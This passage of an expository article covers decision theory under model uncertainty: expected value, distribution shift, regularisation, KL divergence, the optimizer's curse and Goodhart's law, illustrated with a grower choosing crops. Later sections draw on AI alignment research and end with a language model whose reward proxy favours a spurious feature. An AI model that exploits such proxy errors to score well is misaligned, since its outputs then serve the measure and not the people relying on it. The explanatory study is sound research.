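# Uncertainty as possible distribution shift, and the case for conservative action instead of full optimisation

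## Beliefs, reality and the rule of maximising expected value

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a computer program, should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The standard advice is to estimate how good each option would be on average and take the one that is best by the agent's own estimate. According to an argument with roots in economics, statistics and research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), this advice can fail in a predictable way. An agent's beliefs are a model of the world, and an option can be rated highest because the model is wrong. On this view, an agent that takes this possibility seriously should hold back from the top-rated option and stay closer to safe or familiar ones. Some Bayesians, who express all uncertainty as probability, think this restraint is unnecessary. They think an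 agent that doubts its model should include that doubt in its probabilities and then choose the option that is best on average, as before.

### Expected value

A grower must choose between two crops before she knows whether the season will be wet or dry. She gives a wet season a probability of 0.9 and a dry one 0.1. Those two numbers are her *belief distribution*, the probabilities an agent assigns to the ways the world might be. The risky crop does very well in a wet season but disastrously in a dry one, while the familiar crop does tolerably in both.

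| Crop | Payoff if wet (0.9) | Payoff if dry (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 20 | −40 | 14 |
| Familiar | 10 | 8 | 9.8 |

The expected value of a crop is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of the season in which it occurs. For the bold crop that is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−40) = 14, and for the familiar crop 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8. A *maximiser* is an agent that takes the option with the highest expected value under its belief distribution, so it plants the bold crop.

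The payoffs measure utility, the worth of an outcome to the person who gets it, not money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 argument that a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, but a pauper may not. Decision theorists measure utility through gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, a traveller likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. If the grower's payoffs are utilities of this kind, the −40 already includes her dread of a ruinous season. Any further caution needs a reason other than ordinary risk aversion about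 money, which the utilities already reflect.

### Why maximise, and what the theorems leave open

One defence of the rule is that maximising should do best in the long run, because by the law of large numbers the average result of many independent repetitions of a gamble is almost certainly close to the gamble's expected value. The usual replies, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, are that people choose a career or a spouse a handful of times at most, and that successive choices are often not independent. A less usual reply is that the average converges on the expected value under the actual probabilities of the seasons, whatever the grower believes. If wet seasons in fact come seven years in ten, the bold crop averages 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 40 = 2 a year, and the familiar crop 9.4. A grower who kept maximising with her estimate of 0.9 would plant the bold crop every year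 and average 2.

A more ambitious defence derives the rule from consistency alone. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem of this sort in 1944. They considered preferences among lotteries and laid down four conditions:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** if she ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, she ranks C at least as high as A.
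- **Continuity:** roughly, no prize is so bad that she would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its chance.
- **Independence:** a component that two lotteries share makes no difference to which of them she prefers.

Her preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function under which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The probabilities are given as part of each lottery, as they are in roulette.

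In 1954, Leonard Savage showed how to derive an agent's probabilities from her preferences between bets instead of assuming them. The agent chooses among acts, each of which yields a definite outcome in each possible state of the world. If she would rather bet on a wet season than on a dry one for the same prize, she thinks a wet season is more likely. If her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, exactly one probability function, combined with a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit, represents her as maximising expected utility.

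The probabilities are the agent's own, and neither theorem connects them with how often it rains. For a neighbour with the same payoffs who gives a wet season a probability of 0.3, the bold crop has an expected value of −22 and the familiar crop 8.6, so he plants the familiar one. Both growers can satisfy every axiom, even though at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather. The omission is deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside whether the agent's beliefs are reasonable. It also gives the example of a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but must still ask whether they apply to the day of her climb.

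Philosophers dispute even what the theorems do show. Some reject an axiom. Others, including Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, object that an agent who *can* be described as maximising expected utility need not have those probabilities and utilities, since her preferences also fit other descriptions in which she does not maximise expected utility. The case for conservative action can start from the more modest claim that coherent beliefs may be false.

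Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, points to calibration as the condition for safely acting on probabilities that differ from the best available ones. A forecaster is calibrated if nine in ten of the seasons to which she gives a 0.9 chance of being wet turn out wet, and likewise for every other probability she gives. An agent who maximises expected value using calibrated forecasts does as well, on average across occasions, as anyone could with only those forecasts to go on. This guarantee is limited because calibrated forecasts can carry little information. A forecaster who ignores current conditions and quotes the long-run frequency of wet seasons every year is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts give very little help in deciding what to do in a particular year. Calibration also depends on the environment, so a good record from past seasons no longer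 shows that the forecasts are calibrated if weather patterns change.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution that a model assumes or was fitted to and the distribution that governs what happens. In March 2020, a severe shift affected the machine-learning model that Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, used to predict whether an item would be on the shelf at a given shop. According to Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, the company's accuracy measure fell from 93% to 61% as customers began to stockpile toilet paper, eggs and hand sanitiser. The model may still have described shopping in February well. The engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days and rescored items every hour instead of every three hours. By June the measure was back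 to about 85%.

This was an *external shift*, meaning that the world differed from the model regardless of what Instacart did. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) lists typical causes, such as a move to a new region, season or market. The grower faces an external shift if the climate has become drier than it was in the records behind her 0.9. She may be unsure which of several rainfall distributions is correct (economists call this ambiguity), or all her candidates may be wrong (misspecification). Either way, her choice of crop doesn't affect the rain, but it greatly affects how much she loses from the error. Each drop of 0.1 in the true probability of a wet season lowers the expected value of the bold crop by 6 and that of the familiar one by only 0.2.

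A *selection-induced shift* is a distribution shift caused by the choice itself. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) describe a protein engineer who measures the fitness of some proteins (how brightly they fluoresce, for example), trains a model on the measurements, and looks for a new protein that the model rates above all the measured ones. The measured proteins come from one distribution. The new protein comes from another, which depends on the measurements through the model and the search. The rule linking protein to fitness stays the same, but the engineer now relies on the model in a region where she has not checked it, and she chose that region because the model's predictions there are high.

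Searching harder tends to make this worse. *Beyond the training set* (2023) follows one such search and finds that the model's error rises dramatically along the path. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) states the general expectation that the shift becomes more severe the more one optimises. Good average accuracy doesn't remove the danger because, as Ma and Zhao (2026) observe in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, a search relies on its model at a single point, the candidate the model ranks highest. They prove that a model's overall fit to the truth can be arbitrarily close to perfect while its top-ranked candidate is the worst available. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. The grower would run the same risk if she used a yield model based on the forty seed varieties already planted in her district to pick the best of a thousand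 others.

Selection-induced shift also differs from shift caused by the world's reaction to a prediction. Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call the latter internal and give the example of a bank that charges an applicant a higher interest rate because its model marks him as a likely defaulter, which then helps cause the default. In the protein case, by contrast, no protein becomes less fit because a model rated it highly. Actual cases seldom involve only one kind of shift. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data that a deployed model meets as a mixture, with weight 1 − α on the world's reaction to the model and weight α on outside change.

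An agent can shrink a selection-induced shift by selecting less aggressively, because its selection causes the shift. Restraint cannot shrink an external shift, and it limits the damage only if the agent's fallback option depends less on the mistaken belief, as the familiar crop does.

### Regularisation, from curves to actions

Statisticians have long dealt with a related problem in fitting curves. Suppose a researcher has ten measurements of yield against rainfall, each a little off through measurement error and luck. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through all ten points exactly. To do so it must fit the errors as well as the trend, and it often swings wildly between the points and predicts an eleventh badly. *Regularisation* means adding a penalty or constraint that stops an optimiser from pursuing its objective all the way. Instead of minimising the squared error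 alone, the researcher minimises

squared error + λ × (sum of squared coefficients),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the curve runs through every point. As λ grows, the coefficients shrink towards zero and the curve flattens. For a straight line through the origin, y = wx, the best slope works out as w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ), so a penalty strength equal to Σx² halves the slope that the data alone would give. The penalised curve fits the ten points worse, on purpose, in the hope of doing better on the eleventh.

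Here the penalty falls on a belief, and the researcher remains free to maximise with the smoother curve once she has it. She could also leave the belief alone and penalise what she does with it. Both approaches appear in offline optimisation, the task of finding a good design from a fixed stock of old data. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, warn that optimisation there can exploit a model's inaccuracies in regions the data never reached. Most of the existing methods, according to *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025), regularise either the training of the model or the search that uses it. For actions, a common form of the rule is to maximise

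expected value − λ × (departure from a reference policy),

where the *reference policy* is the familiar or trusted pattern of action. If the grower's reference policy is to plant the familiar crop, a penalty of more than 4.2 on the bold crop, the difference between 14 and 9.8, reverses her choice even though her beliefs about the weather stay as they were. Other rules restrain the agent without an explicit penalty; a quantilizer, for instance, picks at random from the better options that a reference policy would produce.

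It is harder to decide how cautious to be when choosing actions than when fitting curves. A researcher fitting a curve can set a few measurements aside, fit the curve to the rest, and adjust λ until the curve predicts the set-aside points well. An agent considering something new often has no data to set aside, because nobody has tried it. It must still decide how far from experience is too far, and *Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* criticises earlier methods for making that decision ad hoc. The best designs may also lie where the data are thin, which *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) identifies as the key difficulty of the field. In that case, a penalty on unfamiliar options also penalises good ones.

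### KL divergence

To penalise departure from a reference policy, one needs a measure of departure. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. For distributions P and Q over the same possibilities,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over every possibility x. It takes the logarithm of how many times more probable x is under P than under Q, and averages that logarithm using the probabilities in P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical.

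KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Let Q be the grower's belief (0.9 wet, 0.1 dry) and P the true distribution (0.7 wet, 0.3 dry). Then KL(P‖Q) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1), about 0.154 nats, while KL(Q‖P) is about 0.116. The difference is much larger if she is certain of a wet season, so that Q gives a dry one zero probability. KL(P‖Q) is then infinite, because her model rules out something that can happen. KL(Q‖P) is only about 0.357, because it is an average under her own belief, which gives dry seasons no weight.

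The same asymmetry appears when the distributions describe behaviour instead of weather. If the agent's policy comes first and the reference policy second, the divergence is infinite when the agent ever does something the reference policy never does, but stays finite when the agent only drops some of the reference policy's actions. In the opposite order, the divergence is infinite if the agent drops any of those actions entirely, but adding a small chance of something wholly new barely increases it. A penalty meant to keep an agent to familiar kinds of action therefore needs the agent's policy in first place.

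## Reading uncertainty as a possible distribution shift

The argument for restraint starts from the gap between the grower's 0.9 and the true probability of a wet season. Its opening steps are short:

1. An agent computes expected value under its belief distribution.
2. What happens follows the distribution that governs the world, whatever the agent believes.
3. To doubt one's model is to allow that these two distributions differ.
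4. The agent can therefore represent its doubt as a set of distributions around the belief distribution, or as a cost on moving away from it.

These four steps don't yet establish that the grower should plant the familiar crop. That conclusion also requires a premise about how to choose when in doubt, which someone could reject while accepting all four steps.

### Beliefs and outcomes

The first premise holds by definition for a maximiser, but it leaves out how far the agent trusts its probabilities. The economists Hansen and Sargent point out in their book chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* that the standard theory "imposes full confidence" in the agent's probabilities. The bold crop scores 14 whether the 0.9 comes from a century of rainfall records or from a hunch. When a firm or a machine does the calculation, the distribution it uses may not be anyone's considered belief.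 Demski (2019) argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a post on an AI alignment research forum, that the distribution designers build into an AI system is unlikely to match their own uncertainty exactly, so they have to hope it is good enough.

The second premise assumes that some distribution governs the weather. A strict subjectivist, for whom probabilities are only degrees of belief, will deny this. On this view, next season will be wet or dry, and there is no true probability of 0.7 for the grower's 0.9 to differ from. One answer is to appeal to frequencies. If seven seasons in ten turn out wet, that is a fact anyone can compare with 0.9. This is enough for Instacart, which makes the same kind of prediction repeatedly, but it helps less with a one-off decision.

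Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, offers a reading that doesn't require objective chances. The "correct" distribution is the one the agent's beliefs would settle on if she kept receiving information she regards as good evidence. A shift is then a gap between her current beliefs and those eventual beliefs. The second premise still holds on this reading, but as a claim about the agent's future opinions rather than about the weather.

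### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

The third premise is false for much of what people call uncertainty. Someone about to toss a fair coin does not know how it will land, but she has no reason to suspect that the real probabilities differ from the even odds she assumes. The premise concerns doubt about a model, which must be distinguished from ordinary chance. Hansen and Sargent distinguish risk (unknown outcomes with known probabilities), ambiguity (unknown weights on alternative models) and misspecification (unknown flaws in the probabilities that a model supplies). Formenti separates ambiguity from misspecification by asking whether the agent assumes that the truth is among her candidate models, an assumption that statisticians call realizability.

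| Kind of uncertainty | The grower's situation | Can the truth differ from her belief distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | She knows that the probability of a wet season is 0.9 | No |
| Ambiguity | She knows that it is either 0.85 or 0.95 | Yes, but it is one of the candidates |
| Misspecification | She has the candidates 0.85 and 0.95, and both may be wrong | Yes, and the candidates don't limit how far |

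Suppose she gives the two candidates equal weight, which yields her usual 0.9, and the true probability is 0.7. No weights on 0.85 and 0.95 can produce 0.7. Evidence can change an agent's weights but can't add a candidate she never considered, so as dry seasons accumulate, her estimate will move towards 0.85, the nearer candidate, and stop there. At 0.85 the bold crop still looks better, at 11 against 9.7, so she keeps planting it and averaging 2.

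She should perhaps have considered more candidates. If she spreads her belief over every probability from 0 to 1, her records will in time lead her to 0.7, provided the seasons are independent draws with a fixed probability. If the climate is drying, or if droughts come in runs, all of her candidates are wrong again, because they all assume such draws. She can widen her beliefs once more to include those cases, but defenders and critics of Bayesian reasoning disagree mainly about whether such widening can ever be enough.

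Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, build a theory of choice for agents who fear that all their candidate models are wrong. They distinguish *structured* models, which have a scientific or other substantive motivation, from *unstructured* ones, which are probability distributions with no such motivation. The agent doesn't believe in the unstructured models and uses them only to ask what would happen if the structured ones were somewhat wrong. Bocconi University's *When Models Are Wrong*, a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of a government deciding how to tax carbon emissions. The government relies on climate scenarios from several scientific communities but can't know whether any of the underlying models captures the dynamics that matter most.

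Reading uncertainty as a possible distribution shift fits this case best, because an unstructured model, like a possible shift, is a distribution at some distance from everything the agent believes. The reading fits ambiguity less closely. The agent's average over her candidate models will probably differ from the truth, but she already has a list of the models that could be true, so she doesn't need to consider distances.

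Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make this difference precise with a theorem in the same paper. They call an agent misspecification neutral if it always follows its structured models when they agree on which of two options is better. Within their framework, these are exactly the agents who judge each option by its worst expected value among the structured models. Even under this cautious-sounding rule, the grower with candidates 0.85 and 0.95 scores the bold crop at 11 and the familiar crop at 9.7, so she plants the bold one. The rule protects her against the worse of her two candidates but not against 0.7, which is not among them.

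### Why a Bayesian expects no shift

The main objection to the third premise comes from Bayesians who put all of their doubt inside one distribution. Suppose the grower thinks there is a 0.75 chance that her district's climate brings wet seasons 95% of the time, and a 0.25 chance that it is drier and brings them 75% of the time. Her overall probability of a wet season is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9. She is certain that the true probability is not 0.9, but her doubt about the climate doesn't change her choice. The bold crop is worth 17 in the wetter climate and 5 in the drier one, so its expected value is still 0.75 × 17 + 0.25 × 5 = 14.

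Expected value is linear in the probability of a wet season, so possible errors in either direction cancel whenever the weighted average of the probabilities is 0.9. The grower thinks many shifts are possible but expects no shift on average. If she holds back anyway, she gives up 4.2 units of expected value to protect against errors that her 0.9 estimate already takes into account.

I think the objection is correct about the cases it covers.

 

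An agent who has such weights and trusts them has turned ambiguity into risk. *AISC team report*, a 2023 write-up on alternatives to full optimisation, acknowledges that maximising over an "ideal" belief distribution would be optimal. So the case for restraint depends on agents having uncertainty that they can't fully express as weights.

### Beliefs without a single number

Some philosophers and economists think that a rational agent may have no such weights. They usually start from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both preferences, because the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second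 requires it to be more likely. Formenti considers the preferences defensible when the stakes are high, since each favours the bet with known odds. A follower of Savage will call them a common mistake, and how common they are doesn't show which view is right.

The better argument for indeterminate beliefs is that precise ones can be arbitrary. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, considers someone trying to judge whether a pause in AI development would lower or raise the risk of a global catastrophe. After much thought, she can't say that either is more likely, but they don't seem equally likely to her. If she thought they were, a small piece of new evidence, such as an open letter for a pause growing from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, should tip her towards thinking that a pause helps. It seems reasonable for her to remain undecided, which suggests that she never assigned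 a probability of one half to each outcome.

DiGiovanni represents such a state by a set of distributions and pairs it with a rule called *maximality*, by which an agent prefers one option to another only if the first has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Suppose the grower's set contains every probability of a wet season from 0.8 to 0.95. The expected value of the bold crop then ranges from 8 to 17, and that of the familiar crop from 9.6 to 9.9. Neither crop has the higher expected value across the whole set, so the rule permits both. If the set runs only from 0.85 to 0.95, the bold crop does, and the rule requires her to plant it.

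Critics reply that the endpoints of a set are as arbitrary as a single number, and that a set has two of them. DiGiovanni grants that the endpoints are arbitrary but answers that a set is still less arbitrary than a precise probability. This does little to help the grower, because her decision depends on the lower endpoint. She must plant the bold crop if it is 0.84 but need not if it is 0.8.

Another objection is that maximality permits too much. DiGiovanni accepts that it may permit a very wide range of actions for someone who wants to do the most good over the very long run, but attributes this more to the ambition of that goal than to the rule. The grower has to plant something, but we can't always infer from her choice how likely she thinks each kind of weather is, because she may choose on other grounds, such as a promise to her family never to risk the farm.

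The Bayesian objection relies on a single distribution, so it doesn't apply to someone with indeterminate beliefs. But having indeterminate beliefs is different from thinking that the distribution may have shifted. DiGiovanni distinguishes such beliefs from ordinary adjustments for model uncertainty, and someone who suspends judgement need not think that one of the distributions in her set is the true one.

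### From doubt to a set or a cost

The fourth premise offers two ways to represent doubt, and economists use both. QuantEcon's *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture on the subject, lists *constraint preferences*, which consider only the distributions in a set around the belief, alongside *multiplier preferences*, which put a cost on leaving the belief. A set is an extreme case of a cost, with a charge of zero inside the set and infinity outside it. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues measure the cost of a distribution p from the nearest model q in the agent's structured set Q:

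c<sub>Q</sub>(p) = min over q in Q of c(p, q).

The penalty is zero if p is in Q and positive otherwise. If the grower's only structured model is 0.9 and she sets the penalty at λ per nat of KL divergence, a true probability of 0.7 has a penalty of about 0.154λ. With a low λ she takes distant possibilities seriously, and with an infinite λ she considers only her own model.

A set or penalty of this kind has a serious gap because it leaves out doubt about events that nobody has thought of, which is probably what many people have in mind when they distrust a model. KL divergence is infinite for anything the belief rules out, so if the grower's table contains only wet and dry seasons, no finite λ will make her consider a new crop disease. She could add a third row for "something else" with a small probability, but then she would need a payoff for it.

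A single penalty can also fail to distinguish between kinds of doubt. Hansen and Sargent's 2023 article of the same name shows that one general formula can express either distrust of the weights on several models or distrust of the models themselves. In the published version of their paper, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2025) extend their criterion to cover a Bayesian formulation. Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, asks when an agent with both kinds of distrust needs only one penalty. The example is an investor with two forecasts that agree on the chance of a normal year but disagree on how the remaining probability divides between boom and crash. A bet on a normal year exposes her only to errors in the forecasts, while a bet on a boom also exposes her to errors in the weights she puts on them. Hashidate proves that when both penalties use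 KL divergence, they reduce to one penalty around her average forecast if and only if she penalises both kinds of error at the same rate.

Even a perfect representation of its uncertainty would not by itself give an agent a reason to act conservatively. An optimistic agent could consider the same set of distributions and choose according to the most favourable one. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derive restraint from an explicit axiom, *caution*, under which the agent takes a sure outcome over an uncertain option unless the uncertain option is at least as good under every structured model, after allowing for error in each. The argument from uncertainty to conservative action depends on this premise, which is a substantive assumption. Hansen and Sargent, who are sympathetic to robust choice, warn against the idea that admitting uncertainty should make policy more passive, since waiting can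 be worse than acting.

### How small a shift reverses the choice

The grower can easily calculate how large a shift would change which crop is better. If p is the true probability of a wet season, the bold crop is worth 60p − 40 and the familiar crop 8 + 2p. The two are equal at p = 48/58, or about 0.83, where each is worth about 9.7. Below that probability, for example at 0.7, the familiar crop is better.

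The distance from her belief to this break-even point is just under 0.025 nats, about a sixth of the 0.154 nats to 0.7. KL divergence also gives the average rate at which evidence builds up. If the true probability is 0.83, each independent season adds on average about 0.025 to the natural logarithm of the odds for 0.83 over 0.9. Starting from even odds, she would need about 120 seasons to reach odds of 20 to 1, compared with about 20 seasons if the true probability were 0.7. She could therefore keep records for a lifetime and still be unable to rule out a shift large enough to reverse her choice.

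However, a reversed ranking need not mean a large loss. If the true probability is 0.8, the bold crop earns her only 1.6 less per season on average than the familiar one. If her estimate of 0.9 is right, the familiar crop earns her 4.2 less than the bold one. The break-even point also depends on the payoffs. If the bold crop lost 15 in a dry season instead of 40, the ranking would not reverse until the probability fell to about 0.70. She can therefore work out how wrong her model would have to be to change her decision before she assesses how good it is.

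### Who draws the connection

No single person originated the link between uncertainty and distribution shift. Hansen and Sargent, who call the problem misspecification, describe an agent's lack of confidence using statistical discrepancies between probability distributions. Their formulas build on control theory work dating back to the 1970s.

Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* links uncertainty to distribution shift. In one example, a robot that learned to make coffee on uncluttered surfaces encounters a surface with a vase on it. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so the shift has created uncertainty that the robot cannot resolve alone. Plaut treats uncertainty as a useful proxy for shift when the shift can't be measured directly, and recommends that an uncertain agent ask for help or take a safe fallback action. Plaut also recognises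 that some uncertainty, such as that about a coin flip, is irreducible.

Uncertainty is an imperfect stand-in for distribution shift, because an agent can be badly wrong about a new situation without any usable sign that the situation is new. Plaut and collaborators tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent had learned to collect a coin that was always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then tried several ways of deciding when the agent should ask for help. Asking when it had no strongly preferred action worked fairly well, but some more sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random.

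A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* called Goodhart's law "largely about distributional shift". Under this law, a proxy, a measure that stands in for true value, tends to stop tracking that value once someone optimises it. The commenter drew the hopeful conclusion that an agent with many hypotheses about what is valuable should mostly choose plans that score well under all of them, which will tend to be familiar plans, and should ask for clarification about the rest.

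Demski agreed that one form of the law, in which a proxy fails at extreme values, is basically a distribution shift caused by hard optimisation, but disputed the hopeful conclusion. The hypotheses agree about familiar plans and disagree much more about unfamiliar ones, and there are far more unfamiliar plans to choose from. The plan with the highest average score may well be an unfamiliar one, with very high scores from several hypotheses outweighing a very low score from another.

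## How maximising seeks out the errors in a model

An option can score highly because it is good or because the model overrates it. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring option therefore selects for overrated options as well as good ones. This happens even if the model doesn't overrate options on average and the world hasn't changed since the agent built the model.

### The optimizer's curse

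Suppose the grower tests ten seed varieties that, unknown to her, are equally good. Her trials are unbiased, meaning that a variety's results would average out at its true value over many repeated trials. She plants the variety with the best result. That result was probably lucky, so the harvest will tend to disappoint her. Even when each estimate is unbiased, the estimate for an option chosen because it scored highest is biased upwards. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

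The size of the bias depends on how many options she compares. Suppose the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The winner's error is then the largest of n draws from that curve. The largest draw falls below x only if all n draws do, which has probability F(x)ⁿ, where F(x) is the probability that a single draw falls below x. If f is the density of a single draw, the average of the largest is

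∫ x · n F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ f(x) dx.

| Number of equally good options | Average overrating of the winner |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | about 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | about 3.9σ |

The errors average zero across all ten trials, but 1.54σ among the winners. Selection causes this shift, even though the grower never left the range of her trials. The shift grows slowly with the number of options, and going from 100 to 10,000 adds only about 1.3σ.

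Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the average bias is never negative. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best, and write V for estimates and μ for true values. Then

V<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub> ≥ V<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub> ≥ V<sub>j</sub> − μ<sub>j</sub>.

The first step holds because j is truly the best, and the second because i has the highest estimate. The last term averages zero because luck in the trials doesn't affect which option is truly best. So the first term, the overrating of the chosen option, averages at least zero. The proof doesn't assume bell curves, independent errors or equally good options.

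The curse is milder when the options' true values differ. If three options have true values spaced σ apart, the maximiser picks the best one 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54σ on average. At a spacing of 2σ, the figures are 92% and 0.21σ. The original paper understated these biases as 0.22σ and 0.05σ because of an error in its simulation. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after Tim Nieman pointed out the error.

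Shared errors can help too. If the grower's scale reads high or low for all ten varieties alike, that doesn't change which one ranks first. Smith and Winkler expect shared errors to be common, for instance when several plans for developing an oil field all depend on the same guess about how much oil is there. But a shared error helps only if it shifts the estimates for all the options by similar amounts. An error in the grower's estimate of the chance of a wet season affects the bold crop far more than the familiar one. Suppose the true probability is 0.83, the break-even point where the crops are equally good, and her estimate is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. When it is too high, she plants the bold crop and overrates it by 6. When it is too low, she plants the familiar crop and underrates it by 0.2, so on average she overrates her choice by 2.9.

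A grower who is disappointed by the top-rated variety has not necessarily chosen badly. If every estimate is equally noisy and she has no other information about the varieties, the top-rated one is still her best bet. She can choose badly when unfamiliar options have noisier estimates than familiar ones. Suppose she knows exactly what her usual variety is worth, and each of ten untried varieties is actually worse by σ. At least one of them will beat the usual variety in the trials about 82% of the time. With a hundred untried varieties, this is almost certain, so a maximiser will nearly always replace the usual variety with a worse one. Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that pulls noisy estimates towards a prior expectation, which removes the curse if the prior is right.

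### Regressional and extremal errors

In the seed trials, the estimates differ from the true values only by chance. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) calls this the *regressional* form of Goodhart's law, following Scott Garrabrant's classification. In the *extremal* form, the proxy is accurate within the range where it was checked, but optimisation leads to an option outside that range.

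Suppose that x doses of fertiliser add 10x − x² to the grower's yield. She has tried amounts up to one dose, and the line 9x fits her results to within 0.25. If she can apply up to ten doses, a maximiser that relies on the line will apply all ten and expect a gain of 90. The actual gain is zero, while five doses would have added 25. Even if she repeated her trials until the random error vanished, the line would still fit well up to one dose and overestimate the gain from ten doses by 90.

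A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's post gives the example of smiles, which are ordinarily good evidence that people are happy but would be no evidence in a world with far more lifelike models of smiling faces than actual people. The reviewer regards this kind of breakdown as the usual reason to worry about Goodhart's law and doubts that independent random noise can represent it.

A real search often produces both effects. The protein engineer's search favours candidates whose predicted fitness is too high by chance, and it moves away from the proteins she measured.

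### When the error has heavy tails

Thomas and Kwa ask how much damage the regressional effect can do by itself. In their model, the proxy is U = V + X, where V is true value and X is an error independent of V. An agent draws options at random and keeps only those whose proxy score is at least t. They study how the average true value of the kept options changes as t grows.

If the true value V and the error X both follow bell curves, selecting harder always helps. With equal spreads, options that score 6 have an average true value of 3. Extreme values are so rare under a bell curve that a high score seldom comes from only one of the two. If both standard deviations are 1, a true value of 3 with an error of 3 is about 8,100 times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 6.

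Heavy tails reverse this. Suppose the probability densities of V and X fall off in proportion to exp(−√|x|), which makes extreme values far less rare. For a score of 100, an even split is then about 63 times less likely than 100 from one source and nothing from the other. A very high score therefore comes almost entirely from true value or almost entirely from error. If the errors also have a longer tail than the true values, nearly all the highest scores come from error.

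Thomas and Kwa prove a general version. The average true value returns to what it would be with no selection at all, as t grows without limit, under two conditions:

- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.
- The tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor, meaning that the ratio between their tail probabilities grows faster than t.

If the error X has a lighter tail than an exponential, as with a bell curve or any bounded error, the average true value rises without limit as selection gets stronger, provided true value itself has no ceiling. Even in the heavy-tailed example, mild selection raises true value, and the gain disappears only under stronger selection.

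They call the heavy-tailed result "catastrophic". When one commenter objected that ending up where you started isn't a catastrophe, they replied that they had borrowed the word from *catastrophic forgetting*, the machine-learning term for a system losing one skill entirely while learning another. They also pointed out that selection can't do worse than a random choice as long as the error is independent of true value.

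Independence is therefore a strong assumption, and Thomas and Kwa expect it to fail in practice, because more ambitious plans tend to vary more in true value and to be harder to evaluate. An example from the discussion of their post shows how much the reassuring result for light-tailed errors depends on independence. Suppose true value and error are both normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. If they are independent, options that score 20 have an average true value of 4. Now remove the error from every option whose true value is more than 1 away from the average. The measure is more accurate, but an option that scores 20 is now almost always a middling one with an enormous error, and the average true value of such options is below 1. Selection worked in the first case only because the best options were as likely to be greatly overrated as the ordinary ones.

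*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that penalising KL divergence from a reference policy, a natural response to heavy tails, may not prevent the failure.

### Three possible answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A language model has three possible answers to a question. The true value of an answer is the probability that it is acceptable. The proxy is a learned score that gives a weight of 0.6 to true value and 0.4 to a spurious feature that earned approval in the training data.

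| Answer | Reference probability | True value | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

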